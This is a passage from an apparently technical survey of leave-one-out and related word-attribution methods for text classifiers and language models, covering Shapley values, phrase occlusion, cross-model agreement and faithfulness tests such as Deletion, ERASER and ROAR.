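Accuracy is a better check on individual answers, and the reported accuracy was similar or higher after the correction at all removal rates. However, MCal is trained on the model's own answers to the full questions, so it also learns to reproduce the model's mistakes. Because it is trained to match the answer and not the original probability, an answer that the model gave with a probability of 0.40 counts as much as one it gave with 0.99. The correction can therefore restore the model's original answer but change the probability assigned to it.

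The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. LIME and SHAP picked out more sufficient sets of features after the correction, but the researchers measured this only on brain scans. For text, they show selected MedQA questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. In one, the correction gave more weight to "hematuria", a typical sign of the drug toxicity in that question, and less to "suprapubic". The explanation looks more sensible to a doctor as a result, but this doesn't show that the model relied on "hematuria". The researchers call for expert review and more tests of faithfulness.

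MCal avoids retraining the network, but the corrected classifier is still a different function from the original, so the objection to retrained models applies to it too.

### Evidence for single deletions

None of these experiments compares leave-one-out scores with and without the remedy. Hase and colleagues removed at least 20 per cent of the tokens in their robustness test. Their six-dataset comparison includes removals of 5 per cent, or one or two tokens in a typical SNLI example, but it averages the resulting falls in probability with those from much larger removals.

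MCal's lowest removal rate above zero was 10 per cent. Removing one word from a text of more than twenty words gives a rate closer to 0 than to 10 per cent, so the nearest-rate rule selects the correction fitted to complete texts, which does not adjust for missing words. To use MCal for leave-one-out, we would have to fit it to texts with one word removed.

The closest evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who tested leave-one-out on their RoBERTa models. They scored the tokens, masked the highest-scored share, scored the rest again and continued until every token was masked. They plotted performance as masking increased and measured the area by which this curve fell below the curve for random masking. On SST-2, this area was 51.6 for signed leave-one-out, 31.8 for signed Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for a simple gradient method. Only a search that optimized the masking order directly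 did better, at 56.4. On bAbI-2, an artificial reasoning task, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both scored about 40.

Single-word scores can therefore rank words well in a model trained for masking. The researchers did not run the same test on ordinarily fine-tuned models, because they consider it invalid when masked texts are unfamiliar to the model, so we can't tell how much the training contributed to the result. They also evaluated the scores by masking many words, and they replaced words with [MASK] instead of deleting them.

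Single deletions barely reduced the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifiers, so any gain from training on shortened texts would have to appear mainly in the probabilities. We could test for a gain by fine-tuning several classifiers with and without copies of the training texts that each lack exactly one word. If the training helps, the deletion scores should vary less between seeds, and the probabilities for shortened held-out reviews should match the labels more closely.

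## Repeated evidence, word combinations and longer spans

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and keeps all the others, so its scores don't measure the effect of removing two words together. This would be true even if the classifier handled every shortened text as well as a complete one.

The table uses invented numbers to show what deleting one word at a time can hide. It gives the probability of "positive" for two reviews when we keep or delete two words in each and leave the rest unchanged.

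| Words kept | "great" and "superb" | "not" and "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the first | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Only the second | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.80 |

In the first review, deleting either word lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.95, so both words score 0.02. Deleting both lowers it by 0.47, so someone who saw only the individual scores would wrongly conclude that neither word matters. In the second review, "not" scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and "bad" scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. These scores add up to 1.10, but deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.30.

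### Why the scores do not add up

The interaction between two words is

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

It is zero if each word changes the output by the same amount whether or not the other is present. Rearranging the terms gives

sum of the two scores = [f(both) − f(neither)] + I

For "great" and "superb", I is −0.43, so the scores add up to 0.47 − 0.43 = 0.04. For "not" and "bad", I is 0.80, so the scores add up to 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10. "Great" and "superb" repeat the same evidence, while "not" and "bad" together have an effect that neither word has alone.

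Some of the apparent redundancy can come from the probability scale. If "great" and "superb" each multiplied the odds by 19, whatever else the review contained, together they would give odds of 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. Each word would then score only 0.047 in probability but 4.25 in base-2 log-odds, which is its full effect. In the table, however, each word scores only 0.77 in log-odds when the other is present and would score 4.25 without it, so the second word is largely redundant on either scale.

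Transformers can produce redundancy simply by averaging. In the earlier example of a single attention head, deleting the first of three tokens lowered the output by 1.2, from 0.8 to −0.4. If we add an identical copy of that token, the output rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and deleting either copy lowers it by only 0.4. Deleting both lowers it by 1.6, twice the sum of their individual scores.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) describes a transformer's output with two numbers per token, a value and an importance, instead of a single contribution. In a test on synthetic data, this description fitted the outputs better than an additive model with 15 times as many parameters. One score per word may therefore be too simple to describe what a transformer computes, whichever method produces the scores.

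### Duplicates and prior knowledge

The extreme case of repeated evidence is an exact copy. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies leave-one-out to teams of language-model agents to measure each agent's contribution to the result. When every agent had an identical clone, the leave-one-out scores fell to zero, because the clone could always do the missing agent's work. The paper excludes such teams from its main evaluation, partly because the failure would mostly reflect a limitation of leave-one-out.

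Leave-one-out does better when a conclusion needs several pieces of evidence. *TracLLM* (2025) uses the example of a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two texts, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. Removing either text breaks the argument, so both should get high scores. Testing each text alone would miss them, because neither is enough to support the conclusion. But if the context contains a second copy of each text, the leave-one-out scores could also fall to zero.

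A language model may also have learned a fact in training, so that a passage stating it adds little. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the scores of Liu and colleagues to detect this. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum. With k passages, a passage whose share is at least 1/k counts as support from the context. The method treats a smaller share as a sign that the model relied mainly on what it learned in training.

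This rule can give the wrong result when passages are duplicated. Suppose five passages have scores of 3.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the two with 0.1 are copies of each other. Each copy has a share of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.20, so the rule would classify their content as information the model had already learned. But the model may have needed that information and taken it from whichever copy remained. Removing both copies at once would show which explanation is correct.

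### The Shapley value

The Shapley value also measures a word's effect when other words are missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. To apply it to a text, we start with no words, add them one at a time in some order and record how much each addition changes the output. A word's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

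Two words can be added in two orders, and a word's Shapley value is its average effect across both. "Great" raises the probability by 0.45 when added first and by 0.02 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.235. "Superb" has the same value. "Not" lowers the probability by 0.10 when added first and raises it by 0.70 when added second, so its value is 0.30. "Bad" lowers it by 0.40 when added first and raises it by 0.40 when added second, so its value is 0.

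| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.02 | 0.235 |
| superb | 0.02 | 0.235 |
| not | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| bad | 0.40 | 0 |

In any single order, the changes add up to the difference between the output with all the words and the output with none, because each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. The averages therefore add up to the same difference, which is 0.47 for the first pair and 0.30 for the second. With only two words, a word's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out score minus half the interaction, so each word gets half of the joint effect.

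For n words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The leave-one-out score is the term in which S contains all the other words. Its weight is 1/n, so in a twenty-word review it receives only a twentieth of the total weight in the average.

The Shapley value for "great" is more informative than a score of 0.02, but the value of 0 for "bad" could mislead, because the classifier responds strongly to "bad" in opposite directions depending on whether "not" is present, and these effects cancel in the average. The leave-one-out score of 0.40 gives the effect of deleting "bad" from this review, which the Shapley value does not.

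### More runs and more heavily shortened texts

Calculating exact Shapley values for twenty words requires the model's output for all 1,048,576 possible subsets, while leave-one-out requires only 21 outputs. Programs therefore usually average over a sample of random orders, and the result varies from sample to sample. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found that the highest-ranked words often overlapped little between runs with different random seeds, especially in longer texts, and that stable values took thousands of model evaluations.

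Yang and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, which was up to 60 times faster than the usual methods. The second model's output doesn't vary from run to run, but it can still be wrong about a particular text.

Leave-one-out takes less computation than Shapley values and may be good enough for some purposes. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two as ways of choosing which parts of a context to keep. It found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

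Shapley values also worsen the problem of unfamiliar texts. In a twenty-word review, half of the weight goes to comparisons that add the word to at most nine others, and every order of adding words starts from an empty input. Pham and colleagues' classifiers lost far more accuracy on LIME's samples, which have about half their words removed, than on texts missing a single word. Filling the gaps with words from BERT improved LIME's explanations in several tests that retrain the classifier, but it did not improve their agreement with human highlights.

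Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) show in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that a model's outputs on very short texts can be misleading. They trained an LSTM sentiment classifier on normal examples and also on isolated words with reversed labels. It was as accurate on the normal task as an ordinary LSTM. They then scored words by running each LSTM on one word at a time, and compared the scores with the word weights of a linear sentiment model. The correlation was 0.68 for the ordinary LSTM and −0.38 for the altered one. A Shapley value includes outputs for isolated words, so part of it could reflect behaviour that has no effect on complete reviews.

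### Removing phrases

If we suspect that some words work together, we can delete them as a unit:

a(phrase) = f(x) − f(x without the phrase)

Deleting "not bad" as a unit gives 0.30, the effect of the whole expression, so we don't have to divide it between the words. The method also works for words that are far apart, such as "great" and "superb", but we have to know which ones to delete together. A twenty-word text has 190 pairs of words and 1,140 groups of three. If we search only unbroken phrases, there are 210 to test, including single words and the full text, but we miss repeated evidence in separate parts of a review.

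Jin and colleagues use "not interesting" to show why phrases need their own scores. Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so the word gets a negative sentiment score, although it normally expresses praise. Shapley values divide the phrase's effect between the two words. Separate scores for each word and for the phrase show that "not" has reversed the meaning of "interesting", which neither deletion scores nor Shapley values show.

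These scores still depend on the rest of the text. Jin and colleagues therefore proposed Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which works as follows:

1. Keep the phrase and replace the words around it with words sampled from a language model.
2. Run the classifier on the result.
3. Replace the phrase with padding tokens and run the classifier again.
4. Record the difference between the two outputs, repeat with new surroundings and average the differences.

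The main experiments varied ten neighbouring words and used 20 samples, so each phrase took 40 runs. Input marginalization instead varies the removed word and keeps the surrounding words fixed.

Sampling the surrounding words can reveal a word's effect when another word masks it. Suppose "superb" is close enough to "great" for SOC to replace it, and 30 per cent of the samples contain an equally strong word of praise in its place. "Great" would then score 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.45, or about 0.32, instead of 0.02. If "superb" is outside the sampled region, the score stays low. Jin and colleagues suggest using Shapley values inside SOC for longer texts where evidence outside the sampled region already determines the prediction.

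The evaluation of SOC used a BERT classifier for SST-2 trained without the dataset's phrase labels. It compared phrase scores with human sentiment ratings, and single-word scores with the weights of a linear model.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the original context | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

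The advantage was much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. But both tests favour scores that depend little on context. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, and the human ratings describe a phrase by itself, so a score that correctly showed how an unusual context changed a word's effect could lower the correlation. The results are good evidence that SOC measures the usual effect of a phrase, but weaker evidence about its effect in a particular review.

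Jin and colleagues acknowledge that removing a long phrase can also leave an unfamiliar text. They considered replacing the phrase itself with sampled words, but found no evidence that this improved the results.

### Removing sentences

Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, and the score includes every interaction among the words in that sentence. If "not bad" is in the sentence, we don't have to divide its effect between the two words. Repetition across sentences is still a problem, because deleting one sentence can leave the same evidence in another.

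Liu and colleagues found a high correlation on HotpotQA between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores, which suggests that sentences within a paragraph often interact little. But this comparison doesn't test interactions between paragraphs, and answering a HotpotQA question usually requires combining facts from different paragraphs. The correlation can also be high when the sums are consistently too large or too small, and a few paragraphs may still have strong interactions.

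### Do different models give the same scores?

Longer spans also give more similar scores across models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied whether researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one that they can only query through an online service. For a true-or-false question, they defined the log-odds as

ℓ(x) = log P("true") − log P("false")

where each probability includes variants such as capitalized spellings. The score for a deleted segment i is

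Δℓᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

This is the leave-one-out formula with natural log-odds. Many services return log-probabilities only for the most likely next tokens, which is usually enough to calculate these scores.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, ranging from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those provide no log-probabilities. Their main dataset was BoolQ, with 3,270 passages and questions, and they repeated the sentence tests on three others. On BoolQ they scored 27,516 sentence-level segments and a random 10,000 of the 476,154 words, including parts of the instructions and questions.

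Agreement between two models is the squared correlation of their scores, which is 1 if one model's scores are an exact linear function of the other's. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

| Pairs of models | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 pairs | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Same family (13 pairs) | 0.489 | 0.258 |
| Different families (42 pairs) | 0.439 | 0.161 |
| Both open and run locally (10 pairs) | 0.399 | 0.165 |

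The models' log-odds for the full prompts agreed much better, with a median of 0.718. Much of this agreement came from the models choosing the same answers. The median was 0.498 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.407 among the others. For sentence scores, the medians in these two groups were 0.428 and 0.429.

Two models can depend on different words, so low agreement doesn't mean that the scores are wrong. But the figure of 0.168 is a reason not to use one model's word scores to explain another model.

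### What may explain the gap

Random variation between runs cannot explain the lower agreement for words. The open models gave identical results every time, and their agreement still fell from 0.399 to 0.165.

Another possible explanation is that sentence-level deletion sometimes removes the entire question, which affects all models similarly. To estimate this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same role and position in prompts where both models had given the same pair of answers. The shuffled scores still had a median agreement of 0.175, mostly because of the questions. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and only 0.017 after, so questions account for little of the gap.

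Repeated evidence probably accounts for some of it. The average prompt has about 146 words but only eight sentence-level segments, so deleting a word usually removes far less information than deleting a segment, and the remaining words can often replace what was lost. The shortened text may also be ungrammatical, and models with different training and tokenizers may respond to it differently. When the lost information has little effect, these model-specific responses make up more of the score.

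We can illustrate this by treating each score as the sum of an effect common to both models and an independent effect specific to each. If these effects vary equally in the two models, the ordinary correlation is the common effect's share of the variance. The square roots of the medians give shares of about 67 per cent for sentences and 41 per cent for words. Same-family pairs have a larger advantage at the word level, which fits this explanation because models in a family have more similar training and tokenizers. But the same pattern would appear if related models really relied on more similar words.

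Chlenski and colleagues looked for the cause inside the open models. A deletion changes the model's final vector by Δz, and the score is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

where v is the direction that separates "true" from "false". Agreement on the size of the change, ‖Δz‖, fell from 0.843 for sentences to 0.538 for words. Agreement on the cosine, which shows how far the change points towards either answer, fell from 0.201 to 0.019. They attribute the gap almost entirely to the cosine.

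This shows where the disagreement lies but not why it occurs. The cosine also gives every deletion equal weight, including those that hardly change the final vector. For passage sentences, the same open models agreed at 0.394 on the scores but only at 0.137 on the cosines, so models can still agree on the scores when their agreement on direction is low.

Agreement also depends on how the passage supports the answer. Chlenski and colleagues selected the third of prompts on which a Qwen model's answer depended most on a single passage sentence. For these prompts, each of six hosted models had the same top sentence as Qwen in 76 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with 43 to 53 per cent for the rest. Agreement was weaker when Qwen answered "false". That answer often depends on information missing from the passage, and deleting a sentence cannot assign a score to missing information.

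This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found much closer agreement between Llama models on HotpotQA, with a squared correlation of about 0.88 between the scores from the 8-billion-parameter model and those from the large model. HotpotQA's contexts contain the facts needed for the answer, and a few sentences often determine the response. Liu and colleagues also scored the large model's complete response, while Chlenski and colleagues compared two possible answers.

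We could separate the effects of repeated evidence from those of broken grammar by deleting spans of one, two, four and eight words, and comparing complete phrases with arbitrary spans of the same length. If agreement rises equally for both, the amount of removed text is the more likely cause. If it rises mainly for complete phrases, broken grammar probably matters more.

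## Testing attribution scores

A leave-one-out score is the effect of deleting a word, so it needs no test if that effect is all we want to know. It needs testing when we take a high score to mean that the prediction depended on the word. This is difficult because nobody has a list of the words a trained classifier relied on. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe the paradox that we can judge an explanation only if we already know exactly how the model behaves, but we want the explanation because we don't know this. Planting artificial shortcuts in the training data solves the problem for the planted tokens, but not for a word like "smartest" in a real review.

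Researchers test attribution scores indirectly. They remove the highest-scored words and record how the output changes, retrain the classifier without those words, or compare the scores with the words people consider important.

### Removing words in order of score

The Deletion metric removes words from a text in order of their scores. Pham and colleagues deleted one token at a time, starting with the highest score, until 20 per cent of the tokens were gone, or about four tokens in a typical SST-2 text. They plotted the probability of the target class after each deletion and calculated the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, since deleting important words should quickly reduce the probability.

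Suppose deleting words in one method's order lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and deleting them in another method's order lowers it from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. Both end at the same value, but the areas under the curves are 0.475 and 0.60, so the first method's order is better.

Two related measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. If r is the set of highest-scored words, then

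comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the predicted probability. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those words should leave the probability close to its value for the full text. If the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.25 without the important words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.05.

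These tests are partly circular for leave-one-out. The word with the highest LOO-empty score is the one whose deletion leaves the lowest probability, and a lower probability is a better result on the Deletion metric. No other method can therefore beat LOO-empty at the first step, whatever the classifier. The same is true of scores from replacing words with [UNK] when the test also replaces words with [UNK].

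Leave-one-out is guaranteed to find the best single deletion, but not the best pair. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.97 probability of being positive, and deleting "great", "superb" or "comedy" alone lowers this to 0.95, 0.95 or 0.94. Leave-one-out ranks "comedy" first. But if "great" and "superb" repeat the same evidence, deleting both might lower the probability to 0.50, while deleting "comedy" and "great" lowers it only to 0.92. A method that ranked "great" and "superb" first would do slightly worse than leave-one-out after one deletion and much better after two.

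Sufficiency gives a built-in advantage to a method that scores each word by running the classifier on that word alone. If r contains a single word, the best choice is the word that gives the predicted class the highest probability by itself, and this method would always find it. Leave-one-out scores, however, come from nearly complete texts.

### The same scores under two removal rules

Pham and colleagues showed that the removal rule can determine which method ranks first. Kim and colleagues had tested input marginalization (IM) by replacing the highest-scored words with BERT's most likely prediction instead of deleting them. Pham and colleagues ran the test with both replacement and deletion, and included LOO-empty. The figures are areas, so lower is better.

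| Dataset and test | IM | [PAD] ("zero") | [UNK] | LOO-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

On both datasets, LOO-empty does best and IM worst when the test deletes words, but IM does best when the test replaces them using BERT. On SST-2, LOO-empty drops from first place under deletion to last under replacement. Both tests use the same scores and classifier. When Pham and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with replacement words from RoBERTa, LOO-empty again did best under deletion and IM under replacement.

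The replacement test favors IM less directly than the deletion test favors LOO-empty, because IM averages over ten suggestions and the test uses only the first. However, BERT's first suggestion is often the original word, in which case the test uses up one of its few steps without changing the text or the probability. IM gives predictable words low scores and so tends to rank them late, while LOO-empty may rank them first. This probably explains part of the reversal.

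The figures for IM come from the version with ten suggestions. The original version, with a likelihood cut-off, scored 0.4783 under deletion and 0.4824 under replacement on SST-2, so the reversal doesn't depend on the shortcut.

Pham and colleagues argue that the same bias in principle affects comprehensiveness, sufficiency and Insertion, which adds words back in order of score, but they did not measure it for these three metrics.

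It is sometimes reasonable to test an attribution method with the same deletion rule it uses to compute its scores. For example, someone who wants to delete three words from a blocked message should choose the method that does best when the test deletes three words. Researchers go wrong when they treat that result as evidence that the method is more faithful in general.

### Retraining without the highest-scored words

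ROAR, the test that Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed, is meant to prevent unfamiliar inputs from distorting the result. Pham and colleagues applied it to SST-2 as follows:

1. Score every word in the training and development sets.
2. Remove the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of tokens with the highest scores from each text.
3. Train five new classifiers on the shortened training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the shortened development set.

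Lower accuracy after removal is better, because it suggests that the method found the words that reveal the label. In a second version, BERT replaced the words instead. The table gives the mean accuracy of the five classifiers, which was 92.62 per cent without any removal.

| Test and removal rate | LOO-empty | IM | Random words | p-value, LOO-empty against IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
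| Deleted, 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| Deleted, 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
| Replaced by BERT, 10% | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| Replaced by BERT, 20% | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
| Replaced by BERT, 30% | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

Only the difference at 10 per cent deletion is statistically significant, and it is weak evidence that LOO-empty is better. If the two methods were equally good and the six comparisons independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about one time in four. The results support Pham and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that there is no evidence that IM is better.

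The comparison with random words is much clearer. Deleting the top 10 per cent of words by leave-one-out score lowers accuracy by 18 points, while deleting random words lowers it by about 3. Both methods therefore find words that carry much of the information about the label, even for a new classifier trained on the shortened texts.

ROAR takes a lot of computation because every training text needs scores. For SST-2, with about 70,000 texts of 20 tokens, leave-one-out requires roughly 1.5 million model runs before any retraining starts. The table above then requires training 30 new classifiers for each method.

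### How ROAR can mislead

A retrained classifier may use words that the original ignored. Suppose the original relied only on "great" in reviews that also contain "superb". A faithful explanation would give "great" a high score and "superb" a low one, so ROAR would remove only "great". The new classifier could then remain accurate by learning to use "superb", so the faithful explanation would do badly in the test.

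Cai and colleagues trace this to ROAR's assumption that once the most important features are removed, the rest carry almost no information about the label. That is reasonable only if the original model used all the useful information in the data, which training doesn't guarantee. ROAR therefore tests whether a method finds everything relevant to the task, even though an explanation is supposed to describe one model.

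They also identify what they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive scores and leaves those with negative scores, which can also carry a lot of information. Suppose "bonehead" occurs in 80 negative and 20 positive reviews. ROAR deletes it from, say, 75 of the negative reviews, where it supports the predicted label, but leaves it in the positive reviews, where its score is negative. The word then occurs in 20 positive and 5 negative reviews, so the new classifier can learn to treat it as evidence of a positive review, which it was not in the original data.

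Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that several classes share. They credit Scott Lundberg and colleagues with an earlier observation about two-class problems. Cai and colleagues used only images in their experiments. With 90 per cent of the features removed, three gradient-based methods scored worse than random selection on ROAR.

The text results of Pham and colleagues don't show such a failure for leave-one-out, which did far better than random removal at rates up to 30 per cent. With LIME, however, the retrained classifiers were 75.30 per cent accurate after the top 20 per cent of words were deleted and 77.45 per cent accurate after the top 30 per cent were deleted. Removing more words should not make the task easier, so the pattern of removal may have revealed something about the labels. When BERT filled the gaps in LIME's samples, accuracy fell steadily,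 from 73.99 to 72.22 and 70.82 per cent. The advantage of this version of LIME in the ROAR tests could therefore come partly from the leak.

Cai and colleagues propose to keep the highest-scored features and remove the rest. If the attribution method is good, the model should reach high accuracy after retraining. The method does not have to find every relevant feature, because it is no longer penalized for missing unused duplicates. To save time, they also fine-tune the original model instead of training from scratch, and in the fastest version they update only the classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this takes about a hundredth of the computation. They pair this test with one that removes features by absolute score, so that features with strongly negative scores are removed too.

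In small experiments by Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets under the tests that keep features, as they had expected from theory. They treat this agreement as support for the new tests. But if researchers accept a test because it ranks the expected method first, the test can't provide independent evidence for that method. The expected order also didn't hold on one of their larger models. Integrated Gradients separated relevant from irrelevant features well on a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scoring 21.50, but hardly at all on an image transformer, scoring 3.31. Cai and colleagues blame the attribution method rather than the test. They suggest that the method's straight path passes through long regions where the gradient is uninformative, or that opposing effects cancel out along the path.

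Keeping only the top-scored features can also leak the class label, because the words kept depend on the class being explained. A useless method that kept "the" in every positive review and "of" in every negative one would let a retrained classifier reach perfect accuracy. Updating only the classification layer limits what the model can learn from such a pattern, but does not prevent it from learning the pattern.

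### Agreement with people

We can also compare the highest-scored words with those that people marked. Pham and colleagues prepared the marks differently for each dataset. On SST, they used phrases that had a clear sentiment rating and covered no more than half of the sentence. On e-SNLI, they used words that at least two of the three annotators had marked and, separately, words that all three had marked. On MultiRC, they counted every token of a marked sentence as important.

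The researchers set negative scores to zero, because people had marked only words that support the label, and highlighted every token that scored above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that gave each method its best result. Precision is the share of the method's highlighted tokens that people also marked, and recall is the share of the tokens people marked that the method also highlighted. F1 combines the two into one number. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens selected by both the method and people, divided by the number selected by either.

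| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | LOO-empty | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.276 |
| SST | IM | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.519 | 0.238 |
| e-SNLI, two or more annotators | LOO-empty | 0.487 | 0.616 | 0.544 | 0.342 |
| e-SNLI, two or more annotators | IM | 0.460 | 0.609 | 0.524 | 0.332 |
| e-SNLI, all three annotators | LOO-empty | 0.469 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.341 |
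| e-SNLI, all three annotators | IM | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.457 | 0.281 |
| MultiRC | LOO-empty | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.089 |
| MultiRC | IM | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.044 |

LOO-empty agrees with people better than IM does on every measure except precision on SST. IM may be more precise there because it highlighted fewer tokens (30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for LOO-empty and 37 per cent for people), which makes it easier to avoid wrong ones. On MultiRC, IM highlighted only 6 per cent of the tokens, compared with 16 per cent for people, and missed nearly everything people had marked.

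On SST and MultiRC, highlighting every token would give a better F1 and IoU than both methods, without using the classifier. People marked 37 per cent of the tokens in the SST sentences, so highlighting them all would give a precision and IoU of about 0.37, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.54. On MultiRC, the F1 would be about 0.28 and the IoU 0.16. On e-SNLI, where people marked far fewer tokens, the attribution methods do clearly better than this baseline.

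Even perfect agreement with human highlights would not show that the scores are faithful. People mark the words that justify the correct label to a reader of English. If a classifier labels a review positive because of the word "stone", a faithful method should highlight "stone", even though people would not. A list of emotional words could match the human highlights on film reviews without having any connection to the classifier. On MultiRC, the classifier is wrong in almost a third of cases, so people often marked the evidence for an answer that it did not give.

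Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, scored explanations for three language models on e-SNLI by how well they matched human highlights and how well they did in a removal test. The correlations between the two scores were all between −0.02 and 0.04, over 351 to 493 examples each. Samples of this size are enough to rule out a strong linear relationship, at least for the two methods they tested, attention weights and gradients.

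### Comparing with random words

A removal test can give a good result even for a poor explanation, because deleting many words may damage any text. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the selected words with random sets of the same size. For each text, they keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, remove the others and calculate the share of the original prediction that remains:

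share retained = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s is the prediction score for the full text x, for the kept words r or for the empty input ∅. In their example, the score is 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, and 0.50 for the empty input. The share is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They then calculate the share for 50 random sets of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92 per cent. An explanation no better than random should average about 50 per cent.

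For a given text, s(x) and s(∅) are the same for the explanation and the random sets. So as long as the full text scores higher than the empty input, the win rate depends only on which set of words leaves the higher prediction. This is an advantage because the output for an empty input can be arbitrary.

Equal size also matters in tests that keep each word with some probability instead of fixing the number of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with larger average scores can keep more words in such tests and get better results for that reason alone. It proposes giving every method the same expected share of retained words. Without this correction, LOO-empty might have an advantage over IM on SST, where LOO-empty's scores are larger on average.

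Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and the news topics of AG News. They removed the unselected words either by deletion or by retrieval infill, which replaced them with pieces of other texts from the same dataset, after filtering out words that directly indicate a label.

The largest gap was 44 percentage points, for the attention scores of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on e-SNLI, which won 86.4 per cent of comparisons with deletion and 42.6 per cent with infill. For the same model and dataset, the gradient scores won 83.7 per cent with deletion and 83.4 per cent with infill. The two methods seem about equally good with deletion, but with infill the gradient scores are far better than random and the attention scores are worse than random.

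Such a large gap was unusual. Over the three datasets with short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 cases. Basu and Chakraborty report that the pattern reverses on the long reviews of IMDB:

| Model | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
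| Qwen 2.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 84.6 | 80.5 |

Infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, and only the two Llama models had large gaps. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review severely damages the text, while infill preserves its length. Text length may affect the comparison, but seven models with such different results are too few to establish a rule.

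Using deletion, they also found win rates below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 English settings (seven models, four datasets and two methods). Fourteen of the 18 involved gradient scores. In one review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method selected "a" rather than the adjectives, so it lost to every random set. However, two of the 18 win rates were above 49 per cent, too close to 50 to distinguish from chance with 500 texts. Only two were below 40 per cent, the threshold below which the paper's colour scheme marks an explanation as worse than random.

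Comparing with random sets removes only some of the distortion from unfamiliar text. Random selections and high-scored words can leave different kinds of fragments, and a model may respond differently to a string of adjectives than to a string of articles. In a small test with GPT-2 on SST-2, even with the random comparison, attention scores had a win rate of 59.8 per cent with deletion but only 12.9 per cent with [UNK] and 13.4 per cent with padding.

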